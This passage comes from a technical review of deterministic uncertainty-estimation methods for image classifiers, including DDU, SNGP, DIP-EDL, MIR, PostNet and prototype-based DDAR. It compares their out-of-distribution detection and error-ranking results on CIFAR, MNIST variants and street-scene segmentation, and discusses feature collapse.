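| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

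Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because many clothing pictures had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. The densities of clothing and digits overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, but the ResNet-18 separated them almost completely.

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the overlap to feature collapse, although badly fitted Gaussians could also cause it. The ResNet-18 result is easier to interpret, because if the densities of two groups of images don't overlap, no image in one group has collapsed onto an image in the other. The ResNet-18 had both spectral normalization and a residual architecture, so the experiment does not show which one produced this result.

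### Results on CIFAR

The main comparison uses a Wide ResNet 28-10, with results averaged over 25 training runs. The ensemble has five members, and its score is the entropy of their averaged prediction. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
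| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU has the highest AUROC of any single network on all three sets of unfamiliar images, and it is about as accurate as SNGP and the plain network. Its AUROC is 0.039 higher than SNGP's on house numbers but only 0.002 higher on CIFAR-100. Researchers dispute which SNGP score makes a fair comparison, and Mukhoti and colleagues used the entropy of SNGP's prediction. The ensemble matches DDU on house numbers, scores higher on CIFAR-100 and scores lower on Tiny ImageNet.

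The gain also depends on the architecture. DDU's lead over the plain network on house numbers was 0.034 with the Wide ResNet, but only 0.010 with a ResNet-50.

When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, DDU reached 0.875 against house numbers, compared with 0.774 for the plain network, 0.857 for SNGP and 0.795 for the ensemble. Against Tiny ImageNet, DDU scored 0.831 and the ensemble 0.830. DUQ is missing from this comparison because its one-against-all loss failed to converge with 100 classes. Mukhoti and colleagues also report gains on ImageNet and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although the corruption test measures how well a method detects the corruption, not the network's mistakes.

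The method adds little computing time. Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a photograph. They fitted one Gaussian per class and treated each pixel as a separate example. A prediction took 264 milliseconds, about the same as the plain network's 275. An ensemble of three networks took 876 milliseconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with five passes took 1,577.

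### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning is a more practical test of whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty. Training starts with a few labelled examples, and each round adds labels for the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. A score that is also high for ambiguous inputs wastes labels on them.

In the simplest experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five at a time up to 300, retraining the network after each step. DDU reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, while a plain network with softmax entropy as the selection criterion needed 245. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 labels with disagreement as the criterion and 185 with the entropy of the averaged prediction, but it required three training runs per step. On CIFAR-10 images, DDU clearly beat the plain network and was competitive with the ensemble.

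The differences were larger when most of the available images were ambiguous. With a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the plain network never got much above 50%. DDU and ensemble disagreement also clearly outperformed SNGP, DUQ, the feature density of a VGG-16, and the ensemble's entropy. The pool is extreme, but it directly tests whether a method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

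### From density to pseudo-counts

DDU returns a density and a set of class probabilities but does not combine them. At (2, 8) in the two-class example, its softmax layer still gives class B a probability of 0.9997, so the user has to notice the low density and disregard that probability. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) uses the density to adjust the prediction itself.

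Their method, DIP-EDL, predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It has one parameter per class, which works like a count of observed examples. For class k, the parameter is

α_k + n × q(x) × p(k | x),

where α_k is a prior count, n is the number of training examples, q(x) is the estimated density and p(k | x) is the classifier's probability for the class. The product n × q(x) approximates the number of training examples per unit of volume near x, and the classifier divides this pseudo-count among the classes. The final probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

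In the two-class example, with 10,000 training examples and a prior count of 1 per class, the input (2, 0) gets 796 pseudo-counts and a 99.8% probability of B. The ambiguous input (0, 0) gets 215, split equally between the classes, so the probability is 50% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The unfamiliar input (2, 8) gets practically none, so only the prior counts remain, and the probability is again 50% but with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Both of these predictions are now uncertain, and the standard deviation still distinguishes them.

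Earlier methods in this family, known as evidential deep learning, train a network to output the Dirichlet parameters directly. Carlotti and colleagues prove that with a common loss and a sufficiently flexible network, the parameters have the same sum for every input from the training distribution. A regularization setting fixes this sum, so it does not depend on how much data lies nearby or how large the training set is. When they tested six settings on 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters, the measured uncertainty matched this prediction to within about 0.001 in every case.

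For CIFAR-10, DIP-EDL uses a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization and one Gaussian per class, as DDU does. Raw densities in 640 dimensions can be too small for a computer to represent, so Carlotti and colleagues first rescale the log densities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. After this rescaling, the pseudo-counts no longer correspond to numbers of nearby examples. An input with an average log density gets a density of 1 and a pseudo-count of 40,000, the number of training images. The pseudo-count falls to 1 only when the log density is 10.6 standard deviations below average.

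This makes the predictions slow to become uncertain. Carlotti and colleagues measured uncertainty with a Brier score that compares each prediction for an unfamiliar image with a uniform forecast, so lower is better. DIP-EDL scored better than an ensemble of five networks on both unfamiliar datasets, with 0.111 against 0.420 on house numbers and 0.325 against 0.522 on CIFAR-100, whose images are more like the training images. However, many CIFAR-100 images still had a high enough density to leave the DIP-EDL classifier confident. On familiar images, the ensemble had the better Brier score, 0.059 against 0.098, and the higher accuracy, 96.1% against 95.0%.

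DIP-EDL detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble. Its AUROC was 0.966 for house numbers, against the ensemble's 0.963, and 0.900 for CIFAR-100, against 0.907. Removing the classifier from the formula did not change DIP-EDL's AUROCs, but removing the density lowered them to about 0.5. The density therefore accounts for all of the method's ability to detect unfamiliar images, as in DDU, while the Dirichlet distribution makes the predictions more cautious. Carlotti and colleagues did not compare DIP-EDL with DDU.

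Results were weaker on telescope spectra from the LAMOST survey, where the network was trained to distinguish galaxies from quasars and stars were the unfamiliar class. DIP-EDL and the ensemble both classified familiar spectra with 89.3% accuracy, but DIP-EDL detected stars with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the similarity of the spectra and the limited training data. Feature collapse may also have contributed, since a network that is trained only to tell galaxies from quasars, and reduces each spectrum to 32 features, can lose the information that distinguishes stars.

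## Preserving information by other means

Some methods counter feature collapse by making the network keep more information about its input, without limiting how much it changes distances. Postels and colleagues call the resulting features informative representations. They argue that any guarantee about distances depends on the distance measure chosen, and that the usual one, pixel distance, suits images poorly.

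A network can preserve information without preserving distances. Suppose an extractor maps the input (x1, x2) to the features (x1, 0.0001·x2). It loses no information, since dividing the second feature by 0.0001 recovers x2. But it places the novel input (1, 100) only 0.01 units from the familiar (1, 0), and the GP from the earlier examples would give it a variance of about 0.01. A Gaussian density fitted to the features works better here. If x2 has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.0001, so the novel input lies 100 standard deviations from the mean. All the methods that Postels and colleagues place in this group estimate uncertainty from a density.

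### Reconstructing the input

MIR, which Postels and others proposed in 2020, adds a decoder to the classifier. The decoder is a second network that receives the features and has to reproduce the input from them. Training minimizes

classification loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The decoder is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow down predictions. MIR then fits one Gaussian per class to the features and uses the log density as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, as DDU does.

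Training a network to reconstruct its input can make its features depend on pixel distance again. Suppose the reconstruction error is the sum of squared differences between pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. If the features omit a brightness change of 0.05 across a whole CIFAR-10 image, the error rises by 3,072 × 0.05², or about 7.7. If they omit an object that covers four pixels and changes each of their 12 colour values by 0.5, the error rises by only 3. A network with limited room in its features therefore reduces the error more by recording the brightness change than by recording the object.

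The decoder is also trained only on images from the training set. In the two-point example, a decoder that returns the feature x1 followed by a zero reconstructs both training points perfectly, yet (1, 100) still has the same feature as (1, 0). Reconstruction does not require the network to keep a property that never varies in the training data, and a novel input may differ from the training data in that property.

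Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, observed collapse despite reconstruction. In their toy examples, some features irrelevant to the labels collapsed completely. They also trained a ResNet-18 with different values of λ. On handwritten digits, stronger reconstruction improved performance on coloured versions, but there was no similar benefit on CIFAR-100. Reconstruction did not improve OOD detection, which they attribute to the remaining collapse. They used DUE and a flow-based method called NatPN as output layers, so the experiment tests reconstruction but not MIR as a whole.

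A test by Postels and colleagues was more favourable. They trained small networks on upright digits and then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The more weight MIR gave to reconstruction, the better its uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For the three distance-based methods in the test (DUQ, SNGP and DDU), a stronger constraint did not clearly improve this separation. But the test used only simple digits, the same kind of data on which Charpentier and colleagues found their small gains.

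### Separating individual images

Contrastive training replaces reconstruction with a matching task. It makes two altered versions of each image in a batch, for example by cropping the image or changing its colours. Training pulls the features of the two versions together and pushes them away from the features of the other images. Two pictures of cats then need different features even though they have the same label. DCU, a 2020 method by Winkens and others, first trains a network on this task alone, then trains it on the contrastive and classification losses together, and finally fits Gaussians to the features.

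A low contrastive loss guarantees a minimum amount of information about the input, but this minimum depends on the batch size. Picking one image out of 256 takes 8 bits of information, and picking one out of 4,096 takes 12, so a larger batch can guarantee more. But large batches need a lot of memory. Postels and colleagues left DCU out of their experiments on labelling every pixel of street scenes because it required too much computation.

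The choice of alterations also determines what information the features may lose. If training randomly changes the colours, two versions of an image match only when the features don't depend on colour, and an unfamiliar object that differs mainly in colour can then collapse onto a familiar one. So the alterations must suit the task. In tests by Postels and colleagues, DCU classified 94.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88.2% for a plain network. They attribute the gap to DCU's longer training and heavier use of altered images. These differences also make it hard to isolate the effect of the contrastive loss on uncertainty.

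### Invertible networks and Posterior Networks

An invertible network cannot discard information before its final classification step. One common building block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and returns a and b + m(a), where m can be any network. Subtracting m(a) recovers b, so the block is invertible even if m is not. A residual network is also invertible if the learned part of each block scales distances by a factor below 1. The same condition gives the lower bound on distances in SNGP's theory, so such a network preserves both information and distances.

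The main drawback of these networks is their fixed number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image is represented by 3,072 numbers throughout the network, so each class's Gaussian would need a covariance matrix with 4.7 million distinct entries. Postels and colleagues left these networks out of their comparison because of this constraint and because training is often unstable.

Keeping all the information still doesn't guarantee a useful density. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and an invertible map replaces each input with the share of the distribution that lies below it. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an input of 10, ten standard deviations from the mean, has the same density as an input of 0. Accounting for how much the map stretches or compresses space at each point gives the density of the original input, but Postels and colleagues note that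 even this density can fail on OOD data.

Posterior Networks, or PostNet, use invertible maps only after the feature extractor. For each class, PostNet learns a normalizing flow, an invertible map that turns a complicated distribution of features into a simple Gaussian one. The flow gives a density P(z | c) for features z and class c, and PostNet converts it into a pseudo-count:

α_c = 1 + N_c × P(z | c),

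where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. As in DIP-EDL, these counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, but PostNet trains the extractor and the densities together.

PostNet's loss also rewards Dirichlet distributions with high entropy. Entropy is highest when every α_c is 1, which requires densities near zero. Postels and colleagues argue that this pushes the features of each class to spread out and so counteracts collapse, although the original PostNet paper does not discuss feature collapse. But spreading features out does not by itself preserve information. For example, multiplying every feature by ten lowers the density without adding information about the input.

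In the experiments, PostNet became unstable when its feature extractor had more than ten features, but limiting it to ten or fewer raises the risk of collapse. PostNet matched the plain network's accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10, but reached only 52.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with the plain network's 61.0%.

NatPN, a successor, uses one flow for all classes and a separate classifier for the class probabilities. Charpentier and colleagues ran it with 64 features on CIFAR-100. Its density detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.51 (about chance) with a simple flow and 0.73 with a more flexible one. The extractor trained together with the flow, so its features may have changed too, but the poor density model alone could explain the chance-level score. More features generally improved NatPN's predictions, but too many made training numerically unstable and worsened OOD detection.

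### Reading an earlier layer

Once a layer loses information about the input, later layers can't recover it. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore use probabilistic skip connections, which take features from an earlier layer of an already trained network.

An earlier layer is not automatically better. The raw image retains everything, but its distances are distances between pixels. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore look for a layer that has already organized images by class without making each class too uniform. They do this in four steps:

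1. At every layer, compute the variance within classes as a share of the total variance, a measure of neural collapse.
2. At the same layers, assign each validation image to the class with the nearest mean and record the accuracy.
3. Among the layers where the share is above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is very close to 0.2, combine it with the next layer.
4. Compress the chosen layer's output, fit one Gaussian per class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and fit a new linear classifier for the predictions.

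The compression is necessary because early layers are large. In a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the chosen layer has 131,072 values per image, and its full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss make the calculation manageable by ignoring correlations between the layer's channels. Compression lowered the accuracy of the nearest-mean rule only from 95% to 94% and left the share of variance within classes well above the cutoff.

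They also tested the idea on the example in which the label is the sign of x1. With a tight bound on the layers, two inputs that differed only in x2 had different features at the last layer. With a looser bound, the last layer merged them, but an earlier layer had different features for them.

The main test of OOD detection repeated the Dirty-MNIST experiment, with clothing pictures as the unfamiliar inputs. With feature density as the score, a plain VGG-16 had an AUROC of 0.93, and using an earlier layer raised it to 1.0. VGG-16 has no residual connections, so spectral normalization could not have provided a lower bound on distances. A ResNet-18 scored 0.99 whether it was plain, had spectral normalization or used an earlier layer, leaving little room for improvement. The VGG-16 result is good evidence that information distinguishing clothing from digits was still present earlier in that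 network, but the two are easy to tell apart.

On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss measured only the quality of predictions for familiar images. With the skip connection, a Wide ResNet's calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.005 and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The new classifier also accounts for uncertainty in its own weights, and the comparison does not include this classifier on the last layer's features, so the improvement may come from the classifier rather than the earlier layer.

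### Joining the raw input to the features

A more direct way to rule out collapse is to attach the input itself to the features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, does this with the joined map φ(x) = [f(x), x], where f is a network with spectral normalization. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances between their parts:

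‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖² ≥ ‖x − x′‖².

The joined map therefore never shrinks a distance, even if f maps every input to the same point. If f stretches distances by at most a factor L, the joined map stretches them by at most √(L² + 1), so it is bi-Lipschitz. In the running example, (1, 100) is now 100 units from (1, 0), and the GP gives it a variance of almost exactly 1.

For images, the raw part can overwhelm the learned features. The earlier examples used the kernel exp(−d²/2), which for joined vectors becomes

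exp(−d_f²/2) × exp(−d_x²/2),

where d_f is the distance between the learned features and d_x the distance between the raw inputs. Two inputs count as similar only if both distances are small. Suppose two photographs of cats have identical learned features, but their 3,072 pixel values typically differ by 0.2. Their raw distance is about 11, and the kernel value is below 10⁻²⁶. The GP then learns nothing about one cat from the other, and every new photograph looks novel.

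Multiplying the raw input by 0.01 before joining it to the learned features raises the kernel value for the two cats to 0.994. But if one cat is the only training point, the variance is 0.02 for the other cat and only 0.06 for an unfamiliar image with the same learned features and pixel differences twice as large. No choice of scale helps if the unfamiliar image is no further away in pixels than one cat photograph is from another.

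The Google paper uses a linear output layer with uncertain weights instead of a distance-based kernel. Its variance is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), where S is the covariance matrix of the weights. The paper proves that this variance eventually grows with the square of the distance to the training data. But with the factor of 1 from the inequality above, the guarantee applies only once that distance exceeds the length of the longest training feature vector. At shorter distances, the variance can be very low even in a region with no training data. For example, it is zero for any input whose joined vector is zero.

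The method's main uses are predicting how long people watch videos and how long car journeys take. The inputs are mostly short learned vectors for users, videos and places, so distances between them may mean more than distances between pixels. On KuaiRec, a video dataset, adding the raw input lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 1.404 to 1.372 and the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. A version without uncertain weights also improved in likelihood, from 1.405 to 1.394, so about a third of the gain may reflect better predictions. The comparison did not measure OOD detection or show whether the raw input prevented feature collapse in practice.

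### Comparing features with learned prototypes

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, replace constraints on the extractor with an additional layer. Their method, DDAR, doesn't need residual connections. It learns a set of reference vectors called prototypes (64 or 256 in the image experiments) and describes each input by the cosine similarity between its features and every prototype. It then passes these similarities to class centroids like those in DUQ. Two extra terms in the loss are meant to keep the prototypes different from one another and to make the network use many of them.

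Zhang and colleagues call the new layer distance-preserving, but they prove only that it cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. A layer that maps every input to the same point also satisfies that condition. Cosine similarity adds a form of collapse because it depends only on a vector's direction, so the feature vectors (1, 1) and (50, 50) have the same similarity to every prototype. The layer also can't separate inputs that the extractor has merged, so it can prevent collapse only by changing how the extractor trains.

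Their experiments give the following results, with an ensemble of ten networks for comparison.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.928 | 0.763 |
| MIR | 0.912 | 0.788 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.936 | 0.826 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.949 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.832 |

DDAR scores highest among the single networks, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over DDU is smaller than the variation between training runs. MIR does worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10 but better on CIFAR-100, so reconstruction has no consistent advantage here either.

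Zhang and colleagues took some of the figures in this comparison from earlier papers. They state that every method used a small fully connected network, but the accuracies of around 95% on CIFAR-10 are far above what such networks normally reach. DDU's score of 0.936 is well below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported for it on the same pair of datasets. Because results differ this much between papers, DDAR's lead of 0.013 over DDU on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that prototypes preserve useful information better than spectral normalization does.

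## The objection that feature distance does not measure the risk of error

Spectral normalization, density models and decoders are all meant to give unfamiliar inputs distinctive features. Postels and colleagues object that this may not be enough, because they find distance or density in a single network's feature space a poor guide to how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Users need to know that likelihood to decide whether to trust the prediction.

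### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

In the two-class example used to explain DDU, classes A and B have Gaussian features with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the density at (2, 3) is 24 times lower than at (0, 0). Ranking the inputs by density would therefore place (2, 3) at higher risk. But if both inputs belong to A or B, the classifier is wrong half the time at (0, 0) and only 0.03% of the time at (2, 3). The density at (2, 3) is low because of the second feature, which doesn't help distinguish A from B.

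A real network can have many such features. Suppose we add 638 features to the example, all with the same distribution in both classes, to reach the 640 of a Wide ResNet. The log density of a misclassified input is still about 0.7 lower on average than that of a correctly classified one, but the standard deviation of log density is now about 18. Density therefore ranks errors with an AUROC of only 0.51, where chance is 0.5. The class probability does not depend on the added features, so it ranks errors as well as before.

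Postels and colleagues found in their tests that stronger distance constraints did not reliably help, and they suspect this is because pixel distance suits images poorly. Fortuin and colleagues reply that the network can still transform images into features with more meaningful distances, and that doing so improves its accuracy. But training favors only differences that help to predict the training labels, and an unfamiliar object may differ in other ways.

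Liu and colleagues suggest teaching the network which differences matter by training it on altered images. On CIFAR-10, training with AugMix, one such method, lowered SNGP's calibration error on corrupted images from 0.099 to 0.026. They interpret such gains as a sign of better distance awareness. But AugMix also lowered the plain network's calibration error from 0.153 to 0.035, so most of the benefit did not depend on a distance-aware output layer.

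### One feature extractor among many

The objection is also that SNGP's variance leaves out uncertainty about which features to learn. In the running example, the extractors x1 and x1 + x2 both give the feature −1 for the training point in class A and 1 for the one in class B. For the new input (1, −100), the first extractor gives 1, which points to class B, and the second gives −99, which points to class A. A network that has learned x1 treats this input as familiar. In an ensemble with one network of each kind, the two networks would predict different classes.

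Postels and colleagues express this with a formula. If θ stands for the network's weights and z for its features, the full distribution of the features is

p(z | data) = ∫ p(z | θ, data) × p(θ | data) dθ.

The integral averages over all the weights that are plausible given the data. A deterministic method instead uses the features from a single trained set of weights, so it can understate the uncertainty. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge that SNGP captures only part of the model's uncertainty, and they propose ensembles of HetSNGP networks for that reason.

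Ensembles also capture only part of it, since the members all predict class B if they all learn x1. Fixed weights can't fully explain poor error ranking either, because an ordinary softmax network also has fixed weights, and in the experiments by Postels and colleagues its entropy ranked errors much better than DDU's density did.

### Ranking errors on corrupted images

In those experiments, Postels and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are corrupted versions of the test images. These datasets have 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, they pooled the clean images with all five levels and measured how well uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. They averaged the results over the 15 corruptions and five training runs.

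They call this property calibration, but it differs from the calibration error used elsewhere in this report. Most of the methods do not return probabilities, so the tests measure only how well they rank predictions. One measure is the AUROC for errors. The other is a new one, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which they compute as follows:

1. Sort the predictions from least to most uncertain.
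2. For each k, compute the accuracy of the k least uncertain predictions and divide it by the overall accuracy.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1, so that a random order scores about 0.
4. Divide by the score of a perfect order, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one.

In the introduction's AUROC example, two wrong answers had uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers had 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Sorted from least to most uncertain, the answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, so the accuracies in step 2 are 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% and 60%. Their average is 80.3%, which gives 0.34 when divided by the overall accuracy of 60% and reduced by 1. Putting all three right answers first would give 0.45. The rAULC is the ratio of these two values, 0.75, while the AUROC is 0.83.

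The rAULC penalizes confident errors most heavily, because a wrong answer ranked first lowers all five accuracies, while a wrong answer ranked last lowers only the last accuracy. A negative value means the ranking is worse than random.

The table shows the results for errors and for a separate test of how well the same methods detected house numbers from SVHN. For the ten-member ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, the score is the disagreement between predictions.

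| Method | AUROC for errors, CIFAR-10-C | rAULC, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC for errors, CIFAR-100-C | AUROC for house numbers, CIFAR-10 | AUROC for house numbers, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.741 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.795 |
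| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | 0.843 | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | – | – |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.809 |

DCU, which combines contrastive training with Gaussian densities, provides the clearest support for the objection. It detected house numbers almost perfectly, but it ranked errors only about as well as softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C and slightly worse on CIFAR-100-C. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, DDU was better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers but far worse at ranking errors.

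DDU's results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.663, compared with the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported, so this version also did poorly at the task DDU was designed for. Postels and colleagues used existing code for SNGP and DUQ but wrote their own for DDU. Their DDU classifier was also less accurate than the original (88.4% against 96.0%), and according to their appendix they used only 100 features. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the network was a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-18. Poor features or badly fitted Gaussians could therefore explain much of DDU's low score for detecting errors.

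The case against density is weaker if DDU is excluded. PostNet, DCU and MIR all matched or slightly exceeded softmax entropy in AUROC on CIFAR-10-C, although they fell behind on CIFAR-100-C. These results suggest that density often adds little beyond softmax entropy, but not that it is generally much worse.

### Street scenes

Postels and colleagues then tested semantic segmentation, scoring each pixel's label as a separate prediction. One test set, Cityscapes-C, applies the same 15 corruptions to street photographs. They generated a second, CARLA-C, with a driving simulator, which let them control the conditions. They trained the networks on scenes from four simulated towns with the sun directly overhead. For the test scenes, they either lowered the sun step by step until it was 5 degrees below the horizon or made the rain heavier in four steps.

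| Method | AUROC, Cityscapes-C | rAULC, Cityscapes-C | AUROC, CARLA-C | rAULC, CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

On CARLA-C, DDU's AUROC of 0.467 is below chance, so a wrongly labelled pixel had lower uncertainty than a correctly labelled one more often than not. Because segmentation quality was similar for all six methods, Postels and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in this kind of uncertainty estimate and not in applying the methods to a harder task. But good segmentation doesn't show that the density model fits well. For MIR, they compressed each location's 1,024 features to 32 before fitting the Gaussians,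 which could have discarded useful information.

They also computed densities on a coarse grid and interpolated them to individual pixels, which may put density at a disadvantage along the borders between objects. If the class scores are highest for "road" in one grid cell and for "car" in the next, interpolating them produces a band of high entropy between the cells, whereas interpolating two high densities just gives another high density.

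Feature collapse might explain the below-chance result. In the darkest scenes, the networks tended to label the whole sky as building. If the features of the night sky had collapsed onto those of buildings, their density would be high where the labels were wrong. Postels and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is correct, DDU failed because its features had collapsed, not because density is inherently a poor guide to error.

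Softmax entropy could understate uncertainty in these scenes. In the example that Postels and colleagues show, the softmax network was more confident that the sky was a building than MIR, SNGP or Monte Carlo dropout were. The overall scores hide this difference because they pool easy and hard conditions.

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP was the only deterministic method that consistently outperformed softmax entropy. Their results support this on both CIFAR datasets and Cityscapes-C but not on CARLA-C, where SNGP scored slightly lower than softmax entropy on both measures (0.853 against 0.854 for AUROC and 0.813 against 0.818 for rAULC). These differences are too small to count against SNGP, but it had no advantage on this dataset. The ensemble beat softmax entropy on CARLA-C in AUROC but not in rAULC.

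### Density for novelty, entropy for ambiguity

Defenders of DDU can reply that Postels and colleagues ranked inputs by density alone, leaving out the softmax entropy that DDU uses for ambiguous inputs. In the two-class example, a user might flag any input with a density below 0.0001. Both (0, 0) and (2, 3) would pass, and ranking them by entropy would then correctly identify (0, 0) as the riskier input.

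This division of labour has some theoretical support. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) points out that a softmax output estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, because it does not account for limited training data. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise list OOD detection separately from selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. They rate DDU, DUQ and DUE highly for OOD detection, which is compatible with poor results at ranking errors.

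The reply is only partly convincing, however. Ensemble disagreement is also meant to exclude ambiguity, yet it ranked errors better than softmax entropy on both CIFAR datasets, probably because it still depends on the members' predictions. If the members draw the boundary between two classes in slightly different places, they disagree most about inputs near it, where errors are common. A density model has no information about where the boundary lies.

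The pooled test should also have favored density. Heavily corrupted images are both less familiar and more often misclassified, so a score that detected only the severity of corruption would rank errors better than chance. DDU would still need a rule for combining its two scores, because the best density threshold depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. DIP-EDL has such a rule, but Postels and colleagues did not test it or any other combination of density and entropy.

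SNGP is a stronger reply to the objection because its uncertainty score comes from its class predictions. Postels and colleagues attribute its better results to this, and they advise only against methods that rely purely on feature distances or densities. Their objection therefore does not rule out distance-aware features that affect uncertainty through the prediction. However, their SNGP classifier was more accurate than the plain one on CIFAR-10 (90.3% against 88.2%) and used a different optimization algorithm, so some of its advantage may come from training.

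A single network can also provide separate estimates of ambiguity and novelty. Mucsányi and colleagues start from methods such as SNGP that give each class score a mean μ and a variance σ². They replace the exponential function in softmax with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, because its average has an exact formula:

average of Φ(score) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

Dividing by the sum over the classes then gives approximate class probabilities without random sampling. A similar formula for the average of the square makes it possible to fit a Dirichlet distribution, the form of prediction that DIP-EDL uses.

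Suppose the ambiguous digit and the unfamiliar letter from the discussion of SNGP each have a mean score of zero for both of two classes, with a variance of 0.01 for the digit and 1 for the letter. The fitted distribution is then equivalent to about 158 observations for the digit, split evenly between the classes, but only two for the letter. A user could rank likely errors by the probabilities and detect novelty by the counts, although feature collapse would undermine this approach too.

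### Ensembles of distance-aware networks

Liu and colleagues describe distance awareness and ensembling as separate ways to improve a model, so the two can be combined. An ensemble accounts for different features that fit the data, while a distance-aware output layer changes what each member predicts far from the data. The researchers compared ensembles of ten SNGP networks with ensembles of ten plain networks to test whether the benefits add up.

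| Training data | Model | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One SNGP | 79.3% | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ensemble | 80.4% | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP ensemble | 81.1% | 0.042 | 0.967 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 | One SNGP | 55.3% | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain ensemble | 57.6% | 0.146 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
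| CIFAR-100 | SNGP ensemble | 58.2% | 0.064 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

On CIFAR-10, the SNGP ensemble beat both alternatives on every measure in the table, and its calibration error on corrupted images was less than half of theirs. An ensemble with the GP output layer but no spectral normalization had an equally low calibration error (0.041), so the calibration gain seems to come from the output layer.

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, combining SNGP with an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout did not improve every measure, although they claim that it does. Ensembling made SNGP more accurate and better at recognizing CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, but it did not improve calibration on corrupted images or the detection of house numbers. With dropout, SNGP's calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.030 to 0.128. A likely cause is that averaging predictions that disagree lowers confidence,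 which improves the calibration of an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

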